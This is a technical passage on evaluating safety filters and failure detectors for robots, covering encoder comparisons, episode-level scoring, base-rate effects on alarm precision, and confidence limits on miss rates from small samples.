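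The researchers tested three encoders in a simulated maze where a ball had to avoid walls and a block whose position varied. They trained the first encoder only to predict the world, the second also on safety labels, and the third, a separate network, on safety labels alone. They set each filter's threshold to miss about 2 percent of unsafe actions. They also built 600 pairs of scenes. In each pair, only the block's position differed, so the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other.

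| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Misses when the block was the danger | Scene pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| World model with safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 12% | 10% |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 3% | 86% |

The block was visible in the images, but the world model's encoder had lost the information about it. A separate encoder could recover that information because it worked from the original images. It could not have recovered something the camera never recorded, such as the temperature of the wax.

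All three filters had an overall miss rate of about 2 percent, which hid large differences in how well they detected the block. A developer should therefore also calculate the miss rate for each kind of danger.

The overlap depends on the number of cells and the number of unsafe examples. With 50 groups of encoded states instead of 100, the separate encoder's overlap rose to at least 52 percent, and with 200 it fell to 37 percent. The main test used 100 groups of states and nine of actions, or 900 cells, so a dataset with ten unsafe transitions could put unsafe examples in at most ten of them. The measure is useful for comparing encoders on the same data with the same number of cells, but a low value alone is weak evidence of separation. A high value also doesn't limit how well a classifier can do if it can distinguish cases within a cell. The world model's filter refused 30 percent of safe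 actions, although its overlap was 96 percent.

### Scoring whole episodes

Per-step error rates can mislead when one alarm stops the robot, because rare false alarms add up over a long episode. *SAFE* (2025) scores whole episodes instead. It describes a failure detector for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that follow written instructions. It counts an episode as unsafe if the robot fails its task. At each step, the detector scores the danger from the policy's internal features, and the evaluation keeps the highest score so far. AUROC over episodes is then the probability that a random failed episode has a higher peak score than a random successful one. A brief spike can therefore make a successful episode count as a false alarm, as it would in use.

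The researchers also tested tasks that the detector had not trained on. In one simulator, a simple method based on distances to past successes and failures had an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, compared with 0.90 for one version of SAFE. On unfamiliar tasks, the distance method fell to 0.53, close to chance, while that version of SAFE fell only to 0.85. Testing only on new episodes of the familiar tasks would not have revealed this difference. The scores on familiar tasks may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers used those test episodes to tune settings.

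A detector judged by its peak scores can do well by recognising long episodes. One version of SAFE adds up its step scores, so the total can only grow. If failures last longer than successes, this total could separate them by duration alone. A developer can check for this by calculating the AUROC with episode length as the score.

A peak score also gives credit for an alarm that comes after the failure. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes no later than when the mistake becomes apparent. They average the share caught in time over false alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent, so raising alarms at random at the start of episodes would score 20 out of 100. On a real robot, their detector scored 47.6 on familiar tasks and a version of SAFE scored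 44.5. On unfamiliar tasks, they scored 25.8 and 25.1, not much better than random.

To test a classifier on individual steps, the developer needs to know when each failure began. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) marked that moment by hand, frame by frame, in *FailureSpot*. If the developer instead copied a failed episode's label to every step, correct "safe" labels on the normal early steps would count as misses.

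### What a balanced test set hides

SAFE's real-robot test used 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. Equal numbers help in estimating both error rates and don't distort AUROC, but they overstate how often alarms will be correct if failures are rare in use. A detector that catches 80 percent of failures and raises false alarms on 20 percent of successes is right in 80 percent of its alarms on a balanced test set. If only 5 percent of episodes fail in use, 17 percent of its alarms are right.

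Podolinsky and colleagues calculate a lower limit on the share of correct alarms. If the detector catches at least a share $\beta$ of failures in time, raises false alarms on at most a share $\alpha$ of successes, and a share $\pi$ of episodes fail, the limit is

$$\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta+(1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

With $\beta = 0.35$ and $\alpha = 0.20$, the reported guarantee is that at least 71 percent of alarms are correct. But about 58 percent of the episodes in that dataset were failures. If 5 percent were failures, the same error rates would guarantee only that at least 8 percent of alarms are correct.

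A balanced test set may also contain an unrealistic mix of failures. If the developer stages some failures to reach the target number, the staged ones may be unusually easy to detect or carry traces of how they were made.

### How many unsafe cases are enough?

Suppose a classifier catches all 50 unsafe cases in a test. If the cases are independent and the classifier's true miss rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no misses is $(1-p)^{50}$. This equals 5 percent when $p$ is 5.8 percent, so a perfect result still allows a miss rate near 6 percent at 95 percent confidence.

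| Independent unsafe cases, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A single miss in 50 cases raises the limit to 9.1 percent. Adding safe recordings doesn't help, because they contain no information about misses.

Steps from one episode are not independent. If 50 unsafe images come from five spills and the classifier catches all the images of a spill or none, the test contains only five independent cases. With no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is then 45 percent instead of 5.8 percent. The developer should count unsafe episodes, or calculate confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole episodes. Resampling fails if there are no misses, since every resample will also have none. In that case, the developer can use the formula above with the number of unsafe episodes.

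The wax experiment had 40 recordings for the linear probes and set aside a tenth of them, about four, for evaluation. That is too few to establish that both cameras together (0.979 accuracy) are better than infrared alone (0.969). The difference between colour and infrared is much larger, and the robot trials support it. Those trials also have wide margins of error, since 20 successful lifts out of 20 gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 80 to 100 percent.

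The developer should also assign whole episodes to either training or testing, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The maze researchers split their 3,000 episodes this way and generated the last 1,000 only after finalising every model and setting. They set the filter's threshold using one unsafe action from each of 598 episodes to keep the cases independent.

Small samples are a bigger problem when a developer divides failures by type. Podolinsky and colleagues wanted to measure how accurately their detector identified each type of failure, such as a bad grasp or a dropped object. In one dataset, the smallest classes had only 6 to 16 failures even after the researchers merged rare types. One failure could therefore change a class's accuracy by 6 to 17 percentage points, and the researchers left that dataset out of the analysis.

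Their real-robot tests also had few successes, with only 12 to 14 available for setting each threshold. This was too few to guarantee both a useful detection rate and a low false alarm rate. Even in a larger simulated dataset, their method returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 runs for false alarm targets of 15 percent or more, because the data could not support the required error rates.

Measuring how much the results depend on the choice of test tasks requires testing on more than one set of tasks, not just repeating the training with different random seeds. In two of Podolinsky and colleagues' comparisons, three training runs used the same unfamiliar tasks for testing, so the variation between those runs shows only how much the results depend on training.
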